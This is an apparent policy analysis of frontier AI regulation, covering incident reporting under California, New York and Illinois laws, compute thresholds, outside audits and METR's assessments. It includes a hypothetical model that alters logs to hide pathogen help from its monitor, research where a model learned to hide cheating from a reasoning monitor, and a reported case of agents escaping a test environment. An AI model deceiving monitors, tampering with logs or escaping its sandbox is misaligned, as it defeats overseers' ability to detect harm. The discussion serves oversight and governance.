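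Some details could also help criminals. A report that listed the exact prompts that had defeated a model's safeguards would show others how to defeat them. That is a good reason to send the prompts to the government in confidence, but it doesn't justify withholding the number that worked. Confidential reporting also gathers sensitive information about several companies in one office, which makes that office a target for hackers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

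Complying with several laws is also expensive, mainly because of separate filings, Illinois's audits and the much longer EU report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three frontier laws similar enough to create a de facto national standard. The second view seems right for the main documents, because the three laws list the same ten framework topics, so a framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy the other two. A company can meet all the ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and can amend the report later. The states may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

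The constitutional objection is harder to answer. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is using this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). According to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the company also argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property.

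On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July the Knight Institute, a free speech organization, filed a brief defending the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

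According to Lawfare, the outcome of such cases can depend on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands from the government. American courts are generally more willing to let a government require plain facts about a product than to let it compel an opinion, so SB 53's requirement that model reports include the release date and supported languages should be easy to defend. A summary of catastrophic risk involves more judgement, and a company might argue that the state is forcing it to describe its product as a potential weapon.

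California could reply that SB 53 does not dictate what a developer concludes. A developer chooses its own thresholds and is free to report that it found little risk. If a court still struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, the rest of the law could survive, because SB 53 provides that its remaining parts stay in force if one is invalidated. The requirement to file confidential reports may be safer from challenge, although it also compels speech.

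### An example: a model that deceives its developer

Suppose a large developer sells access to a frontier model, and biology laboratories in the United States and Europe use it. The developer's monitor scans the model's activity logs for signs that the model is helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer confirms that the model has been altering its logs to hide such help from the monitor, though nobody has been hurt.

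This is probably a critical safety incident in all three states, because the model deceived its developer in real use to subvert monitoring. The disputed point would be whether its behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgement first, and could decide that the help was too basic to matter. If it decides that the incident qualifies, it has to report it as follows.

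| | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public is due to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Anonymised annual report, probably in January 2028 |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Anonymised annual report, from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Anonymised annual report, by January 2029 |
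| EU Code | AI Office, through an updated model report | A "reasonable" time, then five business days after the company approves the update | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

The New York and Illinois deadlines could be earlier, because the 72 hours would have started on the previous Friday if the engineer had already seen enough that day to form a reasonable belief that the model was hiding its actions. All three laws would require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a customer seemed about to release a pathogen.

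The states require the first report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU's incident reports contain much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, but the developer might not have to file one. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. If the deception led to no such harm, it would probably be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The developer could still have to update its model report if the near miss undermined the case for considering the risks acceptable. If the log tampering counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have to file an incident report within five days.

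The public might learn nothing about an incident for months, because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may also prefer to keep an annual report vague, since only a few companies train frontier models and a report detailed enough to be useful might identify the company.

Some information could emerge sooner. If the developer fixed the problem by releasing a substantially modified model, it would have to publish a new model report with a summary of its risk assessment. If it materially changed its framework, it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It could not announce that its monitoring was working well, but it is less clear whether leaving an old report containing the same claim online would count as making a misleading statement.

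None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell its customers that the model's logs were unreliable, so other laboratories could go on using the model without knowing.

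## Whether outsiders can check what companies disclose

In the example of the altered logs, officials would learn of the deception only if the developer reported it. If its managers decided that the help was too basic to matter, officials in California and New York would receive no report and would not know there was a decision they could question. Disclosure on its own depends on the company's honesty and on how well it understands its own model.

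*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for more evidence. The "trust but verify" design, which a California report on AI policy first outlined, uses the law to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Lawmakers trust companies to manage risks, because companies have much of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

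So far, California relies more on trusting what companies disclose than on verifying it. SB 53 does not require audits, and Ziosi and colleagues write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It may struggle to keep the experts it needs. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

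### What a check can establish

A company might promise to have two outside teams each test a model's safeguards for 100 hours before its release. Anyone can confirm that the promise is on the company's website, and an auditor with the teams' time records can confirm that they worked those hours. But the model may still be unsafe, because the teams may have been unskilled or may have missed a method that a criminal later finds.

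| What the inspector checks | What the inspector needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company published a safety framework | A web browser | The company may ignore it |
| The company followed its framework | Internal records and interviews | The framework may be too weak |
| The model's risks are acceptable | The model, realistic tests and a sound way to interpret the results | The model may behave differently in use |

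Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. No similar rules define an acceptably safe model, so an AI auditor can more easily confirm that a company kept its promises than that those promises were sufficient.

Outsiders can learn more by attacking a company's safeguards than by reading about them. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

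### Scoring companies from the outside

Researchers without inside access can compare what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to score what companies disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. Its December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

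The researchers had added companies and changed some indicators, so the scores before and after the fall do not come from the same companies taking the same test. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM may have fewer secrets to protect than a frontier developer. A high score means a company has answered the questions, but some of its answers could be wrong.

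The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index involves more judgement. For its December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire, and a panel of experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades reflect the panel's views on what companies should do. They are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any one is safe enough.

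In July 2023, seven companies made the safety pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and nine more signed up later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public conduct to score how well all 16 had kept their pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the pledge to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

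Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, so one that scores zero on disclosure may still protect its weights. Outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company that publishes little from a careless one.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An assessor working inside the company can sometimes check its disclosures. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff surveys and records of how efficiently the company trained its models. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics.

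METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmark estimate of 1.9 times ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4. Ord argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. Readers can assess Ord's objection using the published scores, but they cannot judge whether the redacted evidence answers it.

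METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

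Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Companies that sign the EU's Code already send the AI Office unredacted model reports. A law could also require them to send an outside assessor's full report, which in METR's case ran to about 100 pages.

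METR's analysis also suggests that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made the acceleration seem smaller than it was. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. According to 80,000 Hours, the August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", but METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. The published statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers could not have known how close the company was to the threshold.

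In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing its expectations for future models as well as its current pace.

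Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August report as comparing the pace of research with what it would be without AI. METR's figure of two compares the current pace with the past. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, AI would have made research that has doubled in speed only about 1.8 times as fast. A company could therefore exceed the threshold on one measure but not the other.

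METR depends on the companies for access but not for money. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on the issue, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. One assessor had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the assessor's work.

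METR disclosed all this and noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It still criticised Anthropic, as it had over the February report, but an organisation in a less secure position might not have done so.

Companies do not always use their power to redact. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions came in the assessment whose details would have been most useful to competitors.

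### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need employees who will speak candidly with them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI told Korbak that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, according to his statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that nobody had told him what he had said wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI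 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter outlined, but did not explain what the breach was. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to placing them inside the company.

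Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both sides may be partly right, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. But other employees now have a reason to tell assessors less, especially if they do not know what they are allowed to share.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably not cover staff who talk to an assessor such as METR, which is not among the recipients the law lists. A company could partly fill this gap by agreeing in writing with its assessor on what staff may share and promising not to punish them for sharing it.

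### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

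1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

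Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Its auditing provisions do not specify how much the auditor may see, and they send the findings to the board committee instead of a regulator or the public. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it little access and keep the results private, and still claim to have honoured the accord.

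The board committee could prevent this if its members were willing to challenge management. But even independent directors usually have duties to shareholders, who may want an earlier release. David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei's description seems more accurate, because the accord itself refers to the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

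Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in January 2028. The developer will commission the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please a client who might otherwise hire someone else. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they need licences, follow common standards and can be sued for negligence. AI auditing is too new to have well-tested equivalents of these safeguards.

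The Illinois audits will be most valuable if auditors can inspect internal logs and unreleased models and publish conclusions that the company cannot edit. An auditor who saw only policies and completed checklists could confirm little more than that the company had followed its own procedures. A regulator could make auditors more independent by assigning them from an approved list and collecting the fee from the company, but it would first need enough qualified auditors to fill the list.

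Outside checks need not take a prohibitive amount of labour. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so assessments of that size at ten developers would take about 270, or roughly six people working for a year. But each assessment would cover only one kind of risk, and METR's staff had help from two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

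Auditors could also check a model more easily if they could follow its reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues proposed that developers measure how informative this reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

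An OpenAI experiment from the same year shows that readable reasoning helps monitors catch cheating, and that training can easily make it unreliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95 per cent of certain cheats, against about 60 per cent for one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

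Readable reasoning can also be incomplete, because a model may reach its answer in a way the text does not reflect. Future models might do most of their reasoning in neuralese, strings of numbers that people cannot read. Before his dismissal, Balesni called a proposal to avoid neuralese one of the most important steps the industry could take, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

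A company that kept its models' reasoning readable might fall behind rivals that did not. Korbak and Balesni were therefore working on a standard for several companies, and OpenAI agreed in its statement on the dismissals that preserving readable reasoning requires an industry-wide commitment.

This requirement would be easier to specify in law than corrigibility. An inspector could give the model tasks on which it sometimes cheats, then measure how often a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches the cheating. The law could set a minimum detection rate and require a new test after each major change in training. The result would still be unreliable if the model reasoned more openly in the test than in ordinary use.

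In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### When overseers cannot judge what they see

If this continues, a company could disclose everything and its overseers could still be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. In a similar case on a smaller scale, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let more people examine it, but they might not have agreed on what it meant.

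Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder for models that anyone can use. METR has warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, in which case a company might unknowingly give an auditor false records. It recommends treating the tools that record what models do as security-critical infrastructure, which in practice would mean keeping the logs where the models cannot alter them.

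One reply is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide, but it is hard to reconcile with no acceleration in progress. It also changed the minds of experts such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 and who, according to 80,000 Hours, admitted to having been seriously wrong.

Overseers can also check many things without understanding how a model works internally. They can find out who had access to its weights, whether the monitoring system was running, how many of its alerts staff read, and whether managers released the model after it failed a test. These facts could reveal carelessness at the company, though they would not establish that the model was safe.

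Other AI systems might help overseers interpret evidence that people cannot follow unaided. Overseers would then need a reason to trust those systems, particularly if the company under review supplied them. Overseers could test the systems by planting known faults in the evidence, but this would show only whether the systems could find the kinds of fault that people already know how to plant.

A more demanding approach would put the burden of proof on the company. The EU's Code already requires signatories to justify the risks they accept. A stricter rule could forbid the release or extensive internal use of a model whenever a qualified assessor, given full access, could not confirm the company's safety case. This would give developers a strong reason to build models that outsiders can evaluate. It would also delay some safe models, perhaps until researchers found better ways to test them.

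## Which developers and models the rules cover

In the example of the altered logs, California's law applied because the model met its definition of a frontier model. The law would not have required the developer to report the same deception to the state if the model had been trained with slightly less computing power.

Without some boundary on whom it covers, a law of this kind would make a student who trains a small model for a class file the same paperwork as OpenAI. In SB 53, the legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

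### The boundaries in use

| | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, for the heaviest duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The European Commission |
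| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), as introduced | Computing worth more than $100 million at market prices | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by yearly rule |

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny of models. Regulators can estimate training compute early in a model's development, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

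The EU's compute threshold is more flexible than California's. A provider whose model is above the EU threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk. California's threshold has no such exceptions, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, however dangerous it is.

As computing gets cheaper, a model must use more of it to meet a cost test. Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations today, so that $100 million buys 10^26. If computing becomes 30 per cent cheaper each year, the same money will buy about 2 × 10^26 operations in two years, and the federal bill will no longer cover some models that it would cover today. However, the bill counts the computing used when a system was "developed", which might include experiments and failed runs, while SB 53 counts only training.

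### Frontier models below the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. SB 53 also counts that computing, so these models would still fall outside the law's definition.

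Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Other Claude models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having done so, but he is guessing as an outsider.

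Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. In future, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even without slowing its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material written by other models).

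SB 53 does not mention experiments or synthetic data. A company could spend 10^27 operations having existing models write practice problems, use 5 × 10^25 to train a new model on them, and argue that the new model was below the compute threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes it hard to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals.

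McCandlish also argues that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. But a lower threshold might not have closed it, because nobody was reported hurt, and SB 53 would therefore have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI.

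OpenAI has proposed a more direct remedy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

### What SB 53 attaches to each model

Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition sets no time limit, so on a plain reading, a company that has trained one such model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. Whether it counts as a large developer depends on its revenue in the previous year.

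Even when a developer stays covered, most of the duties apply only to its frontier models. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains Model A with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A year later it trains Model B, which is more capable, with 4 × 10^25 operations.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to Model B? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No; the company must keep one, but only for Model A |
| Public model report | No |
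| Summary of risks from internal use | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | Encouraged but not required |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No, if the statement concerns only Model B |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes |

The EU would presume that Model B poses systemic risk, because it is above 10^25.

California counts later training toward a model's total. If the company put another 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning into Model B, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. But the company could instead make two versions, one for coding and one for biology, and give each 5 × 10^25 operations of extra training. Each would total 9 × 10^25, so neither would be a frontier model.

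### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given result by about six each year. At that rate, a result that now needs 10^26 operations would need 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. The last column holds the price of compute constant at the 10^18 operations per dollar assumed earlier.

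| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |

At this rate, the compute required falls below 10^25 after about 15 months. Anthropic's proposed threshold would therefore help for a while, but to keep covering the same capabilities, a legislature would have to divide the threshold by six every year. By the third year, the law would cover companies and universities with quite modest budgets.

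The later rows are the least certain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer might therefore benefit less than the sixfold estimate implies.

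Experiments at a much smaller scale suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 operations, using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations now would need fewer than 10^25 after a little more than three and a half years. But the experiments left out reinforcement learning and companies' unpublished methods, so they probably understate progress at the frontier. Even at the slower rate, a fixed threshold would be outdated within a few years.

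### Covering models by what they can do

A law could instead cover any model that has a specified dangerous ability or scores above a set level on a general capability index. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this misses everything a model learns afterwards. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model by that index, while allowing o3.

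Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its pretraining loss look worse, since customers do not pay for a low loss. Lowering its score on a capability index would be harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

The main weakness of a capability threshold is that nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until the model exists and someone has tested it well. By then the company may already be using the model. Scores also depend on how testers set up the model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the published scores are not strictly comparable. A company close to a legal threshold would have a reason to test its model in a configuration that lowers the score.

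According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check this. These criteria favour compute as the main trigger. A capability test would work better as a second trigger, for models that turn out to be more dangerous than their compute suggested.

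### Covering companies instead of models

A threshold based on a company's size or research spending would avoid the problem with Model B, since the duties could apply to every powerful model the company trained. An early version of New York's RAISE Act partly took this approach, defining a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, with at least one model costing more than $5 million.

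A company's spending indicates its size better than it indicates how dangerous its models are. A test based only on spending would cover a retailer that spends billions on research into warehouse robots and shopping recommendations, but miss a small company that reproduces a two-year-old frontier model for a few million dollars.

Revenue is an especially poor test for new companies. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. A test based on research spending would cover it, but regulators would need accounting rules for items such as salaries, failed training runs and computing received from an investor.

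California could combine the two approaches by keeping its company test and extending the duties to any model at least as capable as one of the company's own frontier models. Developers already compare their new models with their old ones, so this would be easier to apply than a fixed score for the whole industry. It would cover Model B without adding any small companies, but it would not cover a newcomer that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

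### Letting a regulator update the boundary

A regulator can change a definition faster than a legislature can, but in California only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its public consultation closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it should still be able to consider the new figures because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

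SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency set the threshold number of operations itself from 2027, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, but a model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security rewrite both the model test and the company test each year. A regulator with this power could also publish a list of the models it covers, so companies wouldn't have to guess.

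The same power would let officials target a company they disliked or leave out one they favoured. This is a serious objection in the United States, given the government's disputes with Anthropic. The bill lists factors that the Secretary must consider, including the burden on small businesses and a model's capabilities, but the list ends with any others "the Secretary determines relevant". Narrower criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit this discretion, but they would also slow the updates that the power is meant to allow.

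### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that apply only after a model is released can miss the most capable models for months. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed results for three models it had not released. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan confirmed that the company was already using the November model internally.

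SB 53 handles this fairly well in principle, because its definition of a frontier model depends on training, not release. But the definition only covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if Anthropic used less compute to train the November model, the state would not be entitled to a summary of the model's risks.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a provider places on the market. Its preamble exempts some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is arguably unclear whether those obligations apply to a model with systemic risk that only its developer's own researchers use.

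### Teams that modify open-weight models

Someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original cost. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a team that needs 10^22 would pay about $10,000. SB 53 would not make that team a frontier developer even if the original model took 10^27 operations to train, because the definition depends on how much computing "the person has used". The modified model might count under the federal bill, since somebody spent more than $100 million developing it, but the team would not have $500 million in revenue from it.

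The same gap could apply to a bigger company. Suppose one developer releases an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the resulting model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is arguably a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing to be its frontier developer.

SB 1047 had a separate test for modified models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both tests would cover the second company in some cases, but not the team with $10,000.

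A threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover thousands of harmless projects, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own medical records. A legislature could instead prohibit specific conduct, such as publishing a model after deliberately removing its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. That rule would need no size threshold, but to enforce it the authorities would have to find whoever published the model.

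## Penalties, regulators and enforcement

To enforce a rule, the authorities have to learn that someone broke it, find out who, prove it, impose a penalty large enough to matter and make sure that the conduct changes. Each step is hard with AI developers, for different reasons.

### Detecting a breach

Much of the conduct these laws govern takes place on a company's own servers, and sometimes even the company misses it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If an inspector had asked OpenAI during those days for a list of incidents, an honest answer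 would have left out the attack, the most serious one.

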